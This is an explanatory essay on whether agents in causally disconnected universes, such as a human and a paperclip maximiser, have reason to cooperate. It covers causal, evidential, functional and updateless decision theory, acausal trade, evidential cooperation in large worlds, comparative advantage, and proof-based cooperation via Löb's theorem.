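# Cooperating with agents in other universes, and whether it is wrong to exploit them

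## The question and the ideas it rests on

Cooperation between universes is a problem in ethics and in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. It concerns two agents in universes that have no contact, so neither can message, pay or punish the other, or check that it exists. Each can still do things in its own universe that the other would like done. The problem is whether either has any reason to do them.

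In the hardest version of the question, the other universe's only inhabitant is a paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only goal is that more paperclips exist. It stands for any capable agent whose goal has no value to us, as it does in Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the True Prisoner's Dilemma. You could turn some of your universe's matter into paperclips, and the maximiser could turn some of its matter into things you value, such as flourishing people, but neither of you would ever benefit from what you made yourselves. Should you make the paperclips?

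That is two questions. The first is whether making the paperclips gets you more of what you value, given everything you can work out about the other agent. The second is whether you exploit the maximiser, or fail in a duty to it, if it does its half and you keep all your matter for yourself. The answers can differ. Cooperating might serve your goals even if nobody can wrong a paperclip maximiser, in which case you would make paperclips only as a means to your own goals. It might also be wrong to cheat even if cheating serves your goals better.

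Writers on the subject often mix moral claims about cooperation with claims about what serves an agent's own values. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, urges agents to "relinquish opportunities to exploit" other value systems. He argues that doing so makes similar agents elsewhere more likely to do the same, which serves your own values, though the phrase sounds moral. Gary Drescher named his account of such cooperation "acausal subjunctive morality". LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes it as an ethical system, although the reasoning starts from what each agent can infer about the other's choice.

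### The prisoner's dilemma

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it (Hofstadter 1983, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*). Two players, without communicating, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are from Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

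| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 2, the other gets 2 | You get 0, the other gets 3 |
| **You defect** | You get 3, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get one more by defecting: 3 instead of 2 if they cooperate, or 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The same holds for the other player. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

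In the two-universe case, cooperating means spending resources on the other agent's goal, and defecting means keeping them for your own. Your points measure what you value and the maximiser's points measure paperclips, so your 2 and its 2 are not amounts of the same thing. People on Earth often cooperate in such dilemmas because they will meet again, have signed a contract or have a reputation to protect. None of these reasons applies between universes, so any solution has to come from reasoning about the choice itself.

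### Four decision theories and one exact copy

Suppose the other player is your exact copy, with the same decision procedure and the same information, and is in a separate room. You both know this, and neither of you cares what the other gets.

Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act with the best effects. Your act has no effect on your copy, so the causal theorist uses the same probability *p* that the copy cooperates when evaluating either option. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so the causal theorist defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1.

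Evidential decision theory is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Your choice lets you infer that your copy chooses the same way, so you expect 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, and you therefore cooperate. The argument can still hold when the match is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who matches your choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating against this opponent yields 1.6 on average and defecting yields 1.4.

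Functional decision theory gives the same answer for a different reason. On this view, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both must display 7336. Likewise, when you consider what your procedure might return, you have to imagine you and your copy either both defecting or both cooperating. Mutual cooperation is better for you, so you should cooperate.

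The evidential theorist and the functional theorist agree about the copy case but disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard version of evidential decision theory, you refrain because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. The functional theorist smokes, since a lesion does not compute or predict anybody's decision. The two theorists may therefore disagree about which resemblances between you and a distant agent count in the paperclip case. A mere statistical correlation can be enough for the evidential theorist, while the functional theorist needs the distant agent to be running your reasoning, or something that models it.

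Updateless decision theory is the view that you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. A policy is a full plan, with an act for everything you might observe. In the copy dilemma as it stands, there is nothing to observe before choosing, so being updateless makes no difference. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats updatelessness separately from the other parts of a decision theory and shows that an updateless agent that counts only physical effects still defects against its twin, while an updateless evidential or functional agent cooperates.

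A slight change to the game shows what the updateless view adds. A fair coin decides which of you can help the other, and the helper may pay 1 to give the other 3. Before the toss, the policy "pay if the coin picks me" is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 to you, since your copy will have the same policy. If the coin then picks you, your copy has no move to make, so paying costs you 1 and brings you nothing. A causal or an evidential theorist who takes the result of the toss into account keeps the money. The updateless agent pays, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss. The functional theorist also pays, at least as defined by MacDermott and colleagues, who treat the theory as updatelessness combined with the idea that your copy's choice depends on yours.

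Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. They mostly argue over Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one holding a thousand dollars. A predictor with a 99% record has put a million dollars in the closed box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. David Lewis showed that the dilemma between twins has the same structure. A survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, which Oesterheld cites, found that about 30% of professional philosophers favored taking both boxes, as the causal theorist does, and about 20% favored taking only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking both.

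Those who take both boxes usually leave with a thousand dollars. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, gives the standard defence that they chose rationally in a situation that happens to enrich people who don't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to which act you will take, not to the reasoning behind it, so the situation isn't rigged against rational people. That seems right, but causal theorists can still deny that getting rich is the test of a rational act.

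A causal theorist has one way of cooperating with copies of herself. If she learns tonight that someone will copy her tomorrow, she can bind herself now to cooperate, which causes all the copies to cooperate. Oesterheld points out that this does not work for other universes in general, because nobody creates the agents there by copying a future version of her. (He allows a weaker exception if our universe keeps splitting into branches, as in Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics.) The paperclips therefore bring a convinced causal theorist nothing, which nearly settles the question about her own goals but leaves the moral question open.

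### Acausal trade and logical uncertainty

The argument above does not yet cover a paperclip maximiser, because it is not your copy. Acausal trade is an exchange in which each side acts for the other because it can work out what the other will do, with no contact between them. On LessWrong's account, the traders need not resemble each other or want the same things, and each may have to estimate the probability that the other exists at all. The forum's toy example has one agent whose goal mostly takes time and another whose goal mostly takes space. In a universe with plenty of space but little time, the first agent can do little for its own goal but a great deal for the second's. The second agent can do the same for the first in a universe with plenty of time but little space. Each expects to achieve more if both are the kind of agent that helps the other when its own universe doesn't suit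 its goal. A partner able to predict you will not help if it predicts that you would accept its help and give nothing back. This protection depends on how accurate the partner's predictions are, and a trade also fails if the weaker side has nothing worthwhile to offer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) distinguishes acausal trade, where the agents simulate each other to reach an agreement, from cooperation that rests on similarity alone.

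Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that calculation alone could settle. Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The sensible probability seems to be one half, yet the answer is already fixed, and with enough computing power you could find it without observing the world. You could not work out how a coin under a cup had landed by thought alone. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, and a mathematical truth follows from everything, so it must get probability 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) concludes that a reasoner who respects basic logical constraints cannot be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. *Logical Induction*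 (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses this problem with a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm comes to assign about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. Logical uncertainty matters for cooperation because what a decision procedure will output is itself a logical fact, and because two agents can use an unknown digit as a logical coin, in place of a coin toss that both could see.

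### From superrationality to other universes

The basic argument for cooperating with a similar player was in print by 1977, but Douglas Hofstadter named it and tried it on people. *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each was to reply with a single C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as a move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

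Hofstadter reasoned that if logic determines an answer, every rational player will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who have never met both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, then, and cooperation pays each player more. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on the others to do so. Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

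Some of the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter as well. Charles Brenner cooperated because he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter later wished his letter had told the players to disregard morality and guilt and rely on reasoning alone, so he was asking about self-interest. His argument concerns ideal reasoners, so the result does not refute it. But the result is evidence against assuming that clever people reason alike, and without that assumption the argument gives an actual person little guidance.

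Drescher took up the idea in his book *Good and Real* (2006). The agents he considers are identical or at least similar, so each can use its own behaviour, or even its own source code, to guess what the other will do.

The next stage came on LessWrong in 2009. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about paying up after a coin toss has gone against you, to 19 March, and Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* to 13 August. Dai asked the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm that receives an input and must return an output. The consequences of an output then include what happens in every program that calls the algorithm or something logically equivalent to it. The algorithm never explicitly updates its beliefs on the input, which is why the theory was later called "updateless". *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a forum post from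 2010, puts the idea more simply, "You're all your copies at once." Dai also proposed that a general decision theory should by default allow for every mathematical structure existing physically, so other universes were part of the theory from the start. He left open the problem of how to handle logical uncertainty.

In 2017 Oesterheld combined superrationality with cosmology. He starts from a simpler version of Hofstadter's game, in which each of twenty players either gives every other player $2 or takes $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. If the universe is very large, he argues, it contains agents who think about such choices as we do but want different things, and who care what happens far away. Someone who cares only about suffering, in a world where little suffering remains, may be able to do 1 unit of good by her own values or 100 by the values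 of agents elsewhere. Distant agents face the same kind of choice, and can do more good by her values than by their own. If she chooses to help them, she has reason to expect that agents who think like her will do as much for her values. Treutlein later modeled the proposal, by then called evidential cooperation in large worlds, as a bargaining problem, because agents who agree to cooperate still have to agree on how much each should get.

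### The steps of the decision

Someone deciding whether to make paperclips for an agent in another universe has to take these steps roughly in this order:

1. Describe the case: where the other agent is, whether it is actual or merely possible, and what it wants.
2. Test whether its choice depends on yours, in whatever sense your decision theory recognises. If it doesn't, your own goals give you no reason to make a single paperclip, and you can skip to step 6.
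3. Work out what each side could gain, and find a split that both could accept as fair.
4. Decide whether to keep the bargain once a coin toss has gone your way. You never signed anything, and by then the other side may have nothing left to give you.
5. Decide the same thing where the "coin" was a fact of mathematics, as in Wei Dai's bargaining problem about a digit of pi.
6. Judge whether keeping everything would exploit the other agent, which depends on what makes an advantage unfair and on whether a paperclip maximiser can be a victim of it.
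7. Decide whether you have a moral duty to cooperate, even where your own goals give you no reason to.

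## Describing the case: where the other agent is and what it wants

The phrase "a paperclip maximiser in another universe" could describe several situations, and in some of them making paperclips could never get you anything in return. Descriptions of the case often leave out the details that determine whether trade is possible, and the best-known version includes one that would rule it out.

### The True Prisoner's Dilemma

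In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use S to make paperclips. The two have never dealt with each other and never will again. Just before the link between their dimensions collapses, each has one chance to either cooperate, by leaving an extra share of S alone, or seize that share, which would destroy some of the substance.

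| | The maximiser cooperates | The maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always gains humanity a billion lives and the maximiser one paperclip.

Yudkowsky wrote "The True Prisoner's Dilemma" because he thought the usual story was fake. In that story two accomplices each face a year in prison, and testifying takes a year off your own sentence while adding two to your partner's. The reader has to pretend not to care about the partner, which hardly anyone can do. Most people would rather both stayed silent than walk free at a partner's expense, so their real preferences don't match the payoff table. Few readers feel that way about a paperclip maximiser that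 would trade a billion human lives for two paperclips. Yudkowsky also stipulates that the maximiser feels no pleasure or pain and would not feel betrayed. Defecting while it cooperates then looks morally better as well as more profitable, but two players who both think this way end up with less than if both had cooperated.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the numbers in a payoff table already include everything a player cares about, sympathy for the other player included. Yudkowsky answered that students don't absorb this until they see an example where the numbers really are what they care about. Both seem right. Another commenter worked out that if each player weighed the other's payoff as heavily as their own, the dilemma would disappear, because the two would rank every outcome alike. So sympathy for an imagined partner can change the problem without the reader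 noticing. (Yudkowsky did not tell anyone to defect. When a commenter assumed that he had, he denied it.)

Yudkowsky's case differs from the one about universes with no contact because humanity and the maximiser draw on the same substance, so each can physically take something from the other. His maximiser also cares only about paperclips in its own universe. He specified this so that humanity could not offer to make paperclips here or threaten to destroy them. When LessWrong reposted the essay in 2012 as *[SEQ RERUN] The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader missed this clause and remarked that the people who were saved would need paperclips, which would suit the maximiser. Someone had to quote the clause in response. Without the shared substance, humanity would have nothing to offer a maximiser with that preference.

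### What kind of universe it is

The other universe might be a region of our own, so far away that no signal will ever pass between us, or a separate universe that is just as real as ours. Oesterheld uses the word "multiverse" for both, and Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, sees no philosophical difference between them. He seems right for this decision, since either way the other agent is real and has real matter to use. In practice they differ because a distant region probably obeys the same physics as ours, while a separate universe might not. Different physics would make its contents harder to guess but could also make some things far easier to produce there than here.

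A universe that would have existed if chance had gone differently contains no matter, so its maximiser can't make anything for you. Armstrong imagines that a being called Omega tells you there was a 50% chance of someone else being born in your place, with values that you find stupid. He argues that self-interest gives you no reason to serve those values. A deal made beforehand might have insured you against never existing, but you weren't there to make it, and once you exist it can only leave you worse off. An updateless agent would disagree, because it asks which policy looked best before chance decided who would be born.

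Armstrong allows some exceptions. Agreeing may benefit you if you can't tell whether you are a simulation that someone is running to negotiate the deal in advance, or if many other agents enforce such deals. If every possible world exists, as modal realists believe, the maximiser that "would have" existed does exist, and you can trade with it in the usual way if you care what happens in those worlds. The same applies to a coin toss decided by a quantum event, if Everett was right that the universe branches.

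None of this applies to a universe that mathematics rules out. Suppose the maximiser would have existed only if 17 × 19 were not 323. No possible world contains it, and it never had the kind of chance of existing that a coin toss gives. It could seem possible only to someone who had not done the multiplication. Armstrong uses the same product as an example. An agent whose bargain depends on it is briefly uncertain of the answer and could commit itself to pay during that time, but he thinks it should obviously do the multiplication first. If the bargain depends on a distant digit of pi, the uncertainty lasts until someone has enough computing power to calculate the digit.

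### Where each agent's preferences apply

From here on, we assume that the maximiser exists. We next need to settle whether each of you cares about what happens in the other's universe. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden calls values "universe-wide" if your influence on places that no signal from here could reach would, if large enough, outweigh everything else at stake in your choices. Local values concern only the holder's own surroundings.

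| | The maximiser wants paperclips anywhere | The maximiser wants paperclips only in its own universe |
|---|---|---|
| **You value flourishing people anywhere** | You make paperclips and it makes people, and both gain | It could help you, but you have nothing to give it |
| **You value them only in your own universe** | You could help it, but it has nothing to give you | Neither can help the other |

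Trade is possible only in the top-left cell. A maximiser that only wants more paperclips to exist belongs in the left-hand column, and Yudkowsky's maximiser belongs in the right-hand column.

Your own preferences are less obvious than they look, because they depend on distance. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give fairly little to distant charities, and infers that they care somewhat about faraway events, but less than about near ones. People also want different things at different distances. Someone may favour legal cannabis and still be uneasy when their own daughter starts using it. A maximiser that wanted to repay you would have to go by what you want for strangers you will never meet.

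Oesterheld also requires that a trading partner care about states of the world, and not only about its own acts or states of mind. A "paperclip maximiser" could be an agent that wants paperclips to exist or one that only wants to make them itself. The second kind gains nothing from paperclips that you make.

How easy an agent is to trade with also depends on the exact form of its goal. *Acausal trade: different utilities, different trades*, a companion to Armstrong's post, argues that the easiest partners are agents that want the largest total of something, because anyone anywhere can add to a total. An agent that wants a high average is almost impossible to trade with, since extra copies may lower the average. Another of the post's examples is an agent that wants a network in which every node knows every other node's name. You can't enlarge its network from another universe, because your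 nodes would never learn the names. Likewise, if you value people for being different from one another, a maximiser that makes a trillion near-identical happy people gives you much less than one that makes a trillion varied ones.

### What each side can make, and at what cost

Division of labour on Earth works because people move goods to where others want them. Nothing can move between universes, so you gain nothing from what exists in another universe if you only want things you can use. But if you want something to exist regardless of where, such as people flourishing, you gain even when it exists in a place you will never see.

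The idea has less bearing on what to do for anyone who cares little about events beyond our reach. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to the kind of cooperation Oesterheld proposed, objected that it assumes we care about such events, and the reply granted the point.

Caring about the other universe is still not enough for a trade. Oesterheld describes two universes, one ruled by a queen who wants only paperclips and the other by a king who wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel and knows of the other, and they use the same decision procedure. If the queen makes staples, she makes equally fewer paperclips, and the same tradeoff applies to the king, so they have nothing to gain by helping each other. In a variant, each gets more efficient at making a product the more of it they have made. Each should then specialise in their own favourite product,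 so they still have no reason to trade.

You and the maximiser both gain from trade when each universe is better suited to the other agent's goal. Suppose you each have 100 units of matter. In your universe, a unit can support 1 flourishing life or make 10 tonnes of paperclips. In the maximiser's, it can support 5 lives or make 2 tonnes. If you each work for your own goal, you get 100 lives and the maximiser gets 200 tonnes. If you each work for the other's goal, you get 500 lives and it gets 1,000 tonnes.

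Cooperation can benefit you both even if the maximiser is better at producing both lives and paperclips. Suppose instead that a unit of its matter can support 20 lives or make 30 tonnes of paperclips. Working alone, you still get 100 lives, and it gets 3,000 tonnes. But for each tonne of paperclips you make, you give up a tenth of a life, while the maximiser gives up two thirds of one. Economists call this a comparative advantage in making paperclips. If you turn all your matter into paperclips and the maximiser spends 10 of its units on people, you get 200 lives and it gets 2,700 + 1,000 = 3,700 tonnes. Many other splits would also leave you both better off than working alone, and you would have to settle on one.

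An agent's history may make such a trade less worthwhile. Oesterheld notes that the queen may already excel at making paperclips because she is motivated and experienced, and an agent that has spent its existence on one goal may have built everything around that goal. Some goods also can't be outsourced at all. His "Namuhs" care only about their own species, whose bodies need slightly different laws of physics, so nobody in our universe could make one. Likewise, you couldn't make paperclips for a maximiser that only counts those made of a metal your universe lacks.

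Two goals may also be compatible, so that serving one barely hinders the other. In *Different utilities, different trades*, one agent likes staples and another likes green things, so both can make green staples. Paperclips and people are harder to combine, though a society could presumably use many paperclips.

### What "only a paperclip maximiser" adds

If nobody else lives in the other universe, the maximiser takes matter from no one, whatever it makes with it. If it had neighbours, you would have to ask whether it stole the matter from them and whether your paperclips rewarded the theft. The people it made for you would be the first other inhabitants. They would depend on an agent that doesn't care about them, so the bargain would have to cover looking after them as well as making them.

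That the maximiser feels nothing is a separate stipulation. Yudkowsky had to add it, because wanting only paperclips doesn't imply an inability to suffer. (Whether it could be a moral patient without feelings is a further question.)

The word "only" describes the other universe, and leaves open whether there are more than two universes. This matters for Oesterheld's version of cooperation, in which the agent you help doesn't have to be the one that helps you. You might help one agent, while a third helps you because it reasons in the same way, even though you can't help it. With just two agents, any benefit to you has to come from the one you helped, and a maximiser with local preferences can't be part of a larger group of cooperating agents.

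The number of agents can reverse the answer. *Babyeater's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by Giles, describes a scenario in which humanity has simulated how alien civilisations develop and found ten equally likely sets of values, including its own. Under all ten, distant planets matter no less than one's own. A planet that follows its own best plan scores 10 by its own values and 1 by each of the others. A compromise plan scores 3 by everyone's. With ten planets, one for each set of values, each civilisation gets 10 + 9 = 19 if all go their own way and 30 if all compromise.

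With two planets and the same scores, each gets 10 + 1 = 11 if neither compromises and only 6 if both do. Compromise first gives the higher score at five planets, 15 rather than 14. A plan that makes sense in a multiverse with many agents may therefore waste matter when there is only one maximiser to deal with, unless the two universes differ as much as those in the example above.

### How you could know about it

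In a thought experiment, we can stipulate that the maximiser exists, but nobody in your actual position has been told this. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a sceptical LessWrong post, calls it deeply misleading to describe two agents modelling each other across universes, because neither starts with a description of the other. They have only a general picture of what might exist, and there are more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe.

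Oesterheld's approach avoids part of this objection because it doesn't require picking out one partner. We only need to know roughly which values are common among agents who think about such cooperation. To find out, he suggests studying what people on Earth care about, especially those who accept this kind of reasoning. He also suggests studying the processes that give agents their values, such as biological and cultural evolution and the development of artificial intelligence, to work out what values they would tend to produce elsewhere. He admits that precise predictions are probably very difficult.

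Neither method gives much reason to think the other agent is a paperclip maximiser. An evolved species might well care about its young or about fairness, but it has no obvious reason to care about paperclips. Oesterheld sketches a map of possible values, which he says has no factual basis, and uses paperclip maximisation as his example of a value with no significant following. A paperclip maximiser would more plausibly be an AI whose makers gave it the wrong goal. Finnveden treats such AIs separately from evolved aliens and finds the case for helping them more speculative.

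The maximiser is easy to please once you know about it. *Different utilities, different trades* notes that simple goals are easier to work out and therefore to serve. Your values are harder for the maximiser to serve. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so an agent that got nearly all of them right but left out boredom might fill its universe with one pleasant experience repeated for ever. Oesterheld thinks this is overstated, because such a universe would still be much better than one full of suffering, and he expects that even a rough picture of someone's values would let you do them some good. Even so, it is probably easier for you to serve the maximiser's goal well than for it to serve yours.

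The maximiser also has to expect agents like you to exist. If it has worked out that they are very rare, it has little reason to make people, however sure you are that it exists. And if you think a paperclip *minimiser* is just as likely to exist and to return favours, every paperclip you make would harm one possible partner as much as it helped the other.

Uncertainty about whether the other agent exists lowers the expected return from a trade. In the first example above, you give up 100 lives for certain and get 500 in return if the maximiser exists. Even if it would always repay you, you need to be more than 20% confident that it exists before the expected return exceeds the 100 lives you give up.

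### A checklist

Before asking whether to make the paperclips, a full description of the case should answer these questions:

- Does the maximiser exist, or would it have existed only if a coin toss or a piece of mathematics had come out differently? When did each of you learn this?
- Does it want paperclips to exist anywhere, to exist in its own universe, or to be its own work?
- Do you value flourishing people in places you will never see, and do near-copies count for less?
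- What can a unit of matter produce in each universe, measured by each agent's goal?
- Does anyone else live in the maximiser's universe, and are there agents in further universes who might help you or need your help?
- Can the maximiser suffer?
- How confident is each of you that the other exists, and how well does each know what the other wants?

Here are two cases that differ only in their answer to the second question. In both, a maximiser certainly exists, it knows about you, and it in fact cares only about paperclips. You value flourishing people anywhere, and 100 units of matter on each side yield what they did in the first example.

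If the other agent values paperclips in every universe, a full exchange raises your total from 100 lives to 500 and its total from 200 tonnes of paperclips to 1,000, provided that its choice depends on yours. If it values only the paperclips in its own universe, the 1,000 tonnes you make are worth nothing to it. You have then given up 100 lives, and its goal gives it no reason to make anyone in return.

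## Testing whether your choice is linked to the other agent's

The exchange that turns your 100 lives into 500 works only if the maximiser's choice depends on yours. If it would make people whatever you did, you could keep your matter and still get the people, and if it would never make any, your paperclips would be wasted. As far as your own goals go, you need to know how much more likely the maximiser is to help if you help.

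### How strong the link has to be

Suppose that helping costs you *c* and that the other agent's help is worth *b* to you. Let *p* be the probability that it helps if you help, and *q* the probability that it helps if you don't. Helping is then worth *pb* − *c* on average, and not helping is worth *qb*. So helping pays if

(*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*.

In the example, *c* is 100 lives and *b* is 500, so *p* − *q* has to be more than 0.2. If you think there is only an even chance that the maximiser exists, then *p* − *q*, calculated on the assumption that it does, has to be more than 0.4, because you get no help if it doesn't exist.

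A partner that is likely to cooperate can still fail this test. Suppose a maximiser is 95% likely to make people if you make paperclips, and 90% likely if you don't. Making paperclips then gains you 0.05 × 500 = 25 lives on average, but you give up 100. A less helpful maximiser, with probabilities of 30% and 1%, is a better partner, because your paperclips gain you 0.29 × 500 = 145 lives on average. In the game from Soares and Fallenstein, where you lose 1 by cooperating and gain 2 if your opponent cooperates, you break even against an opponent who matches your choice 75% of the time.

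Decision theorists disagree about what *p* and *q* are. An evidential theorist uses ordinary conditional probabilities. A causal theorist counts only what her act causes, and it causes nothing in the other universe, so for her *p* always equals *q*. A functional theorist imagines her decision procedure returning a different answer and works out what else would then be different.

That last exercise is hard to define. If a program returns "defect", then "the program returns 'cooperate'" is a logical falsehood, and in standard logic anything follows from a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can mislead a procedure that rates acts by searching for proofs about their results. Suppose the procedure rates the options of a program that always picks Low, where High would earn 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't pick Medium. It can therefore prove "if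 the program picks Medium, it earns 3", and may recommend Medium. The procedure avoids this mistake when it rates its own options. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory general method. If one program's output changes, an exact copy's output must change too, but they did not know how the change should carry over to a program that merely resembles the first, as a paperclip maximiser might.

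The maximiser also needs its choice to be linked to yours. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden notes that agents have reason to follow a joint policy if each thinks that following it makes the others more likely to do so too. He therefore has to estimate how much influence each agent thinks it has. In the example, the maximiser would give up 200 tonnes of paperclips to get 1,000, so it also needs a gap of more than 0.2. A very capable maximiser might not have one. If it is an evidential reasoner and has already worked out exactly what you will do, its own choice gives it no new evidence about you, so it keeps its matter. An updateless maximiser could still help, because it would follow the policy that looked best before it worked out what you will do.

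### Weak correlations and many agents

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld first proposed, relies only on the correlation between your choice and the other agent's. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi and Aldred (2024) start with an exact copy of you and make the other player less and less similar. They consider a copy wearing shoes of a different colour, a copy made a day ago, a copy made a year ago, an identical twin, a random human, a random evolved intelligent being, and a random intelligent being of any kind, including AIs. At each step, your choice is weaker evidence about the other player's. A paperclip maximiser belongs in the last group.

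They argue that a weak link can still be enough to make cooperating worthwhile if there are many agents. In their toy model there are 1,000,000 agents, of whom 10,000, including you, share your values. The other 990,000 want things you don't care about, such as paperclips. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth spread evenly across what all the agents value. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 percentage points more likely.

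| Value to you from | If you produce for yourself | If you spread the value |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| The 9,999 others who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| The 990,000 who don't | nothing | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **about $21** | **about $30** |

Cooperating wins, and nearly all of the $30 comes from agents with other values. You lose when you influence agents who share your values to cooperate, because they would otherwise have spent everything on what you want. The result depends mostly on how the two correlations compare. If you halve both, cooperating still wins. But if you lower only the correlation with agents who have other values, cooperating stops winning at about 0.0007, roughly a third of the correlation with agents who share your values. People who want different things may well reason differently too, so the correlation could easily be that low.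 Chi and Aldred call the model limited and say that its results are sensitive to the numbers.

Even a correlation of 0.001 can be worth acting on when there are a million agents. Oesterheld compares the situation to a box of a million balls. If each ball has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, independently of the others, you can be confident that the box holds many blue balls. Likewise, if your links to the agents are independent, you can be confident that you influence some of them. If instead there is a one in a thousand chance that you influence all of them and otherwise you influence none, the average is the same, but you are almost certainly giving something up without influencing anyone.

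If there is only one maximiser, there is no large population to make up for a weak link. When *p* − *q* = 0.001, helping the maximiser is worthwhile only if its help is worth more than 1,000 times what you give up by helping it, and in the example it is worth five times as much. So the argument for large worlds gives you no reason to make paperclips in a world of two agents unless the link between you is strong.

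It is also unclear what counts as making the same choice, since you would be making paperclips and the maximiser would be making people. Chi and Aldred address this with an example of three agents who reason alike. A can take $1 or clap her hands, which gives B $4. B can take $1 or whir her antenna, which gives C $5. C can take $2 or stamp her wheel, which gives A $7. No two of them can help each other, and no two have the same options, but each can see the choice as one between keeping and giving. If all three see it that way, A can expect $7 if she gives and $1 if she keeps. You and the maximiser could match your choices in the same way, provided the maximiser also sees its choice that way.

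### Proof from source code

Agents that can prove things about each other don't have to be alike. Game theorists study this with games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. The simplest program that achieves cooperation cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is very fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy's code turns cooperation into defection. If you used such a program, you could never cooperate with a paperclip maximiser, because its code has to differ from yours at least in the part that specifies its goal.

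A reply to *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a LessWrong post about a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser with the same decision procedure, suggests a better method. Suppose the agents are A and B, and S is the sentence "A keeps the deal if and only if B keeps it". Each agent searches for a proof of S, up to a million steps long, and keeps the deal exactly when it finds one. Both run the same search, so either both find a proof and keep the deal or neither does. S is therefore true. This reasoning is itself a short proof of S, so both agents find a proof and keep the deal. The reply attributes this result to a version of Löb's theorem, but when the two searches are identical, S follows directly from how the programs work.

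Now suppose B cheats by breaking the deal whatever its search finds. S is then true only if A breaks the deal too, and A breaks it exactly when its search finds no proof of S. So S now amounts to "the search finds no proof of S", and any proof that the search found would make S false. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the search fails and A breaks the deal. (S is true in that case, since neither agent keeps the deal. Gödel used a sentence of this kind to show that arithmetic contains truths it can't prove.)

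The agents need Löb's theorem if their searches differ, or if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. The theorem applies to any formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The notation □X means "there is a proof of X". If the system can prove "□X → X", meaning that X is true if it has a proof, then it can prove X. The system can therefore prove "□X → X" only for sentences it can prove anyway, which is surprising because a sound system might seem able to prove it for every sentence.

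The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then X". Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove both that L has a proof and that X follows if it does, so it can prove X. We assumed that X is true if it has a proof, so X is true. We have shown that if L has a proof, then X, which is equivalent to L. This argument therefore proves L, so L has a proof and X follows.

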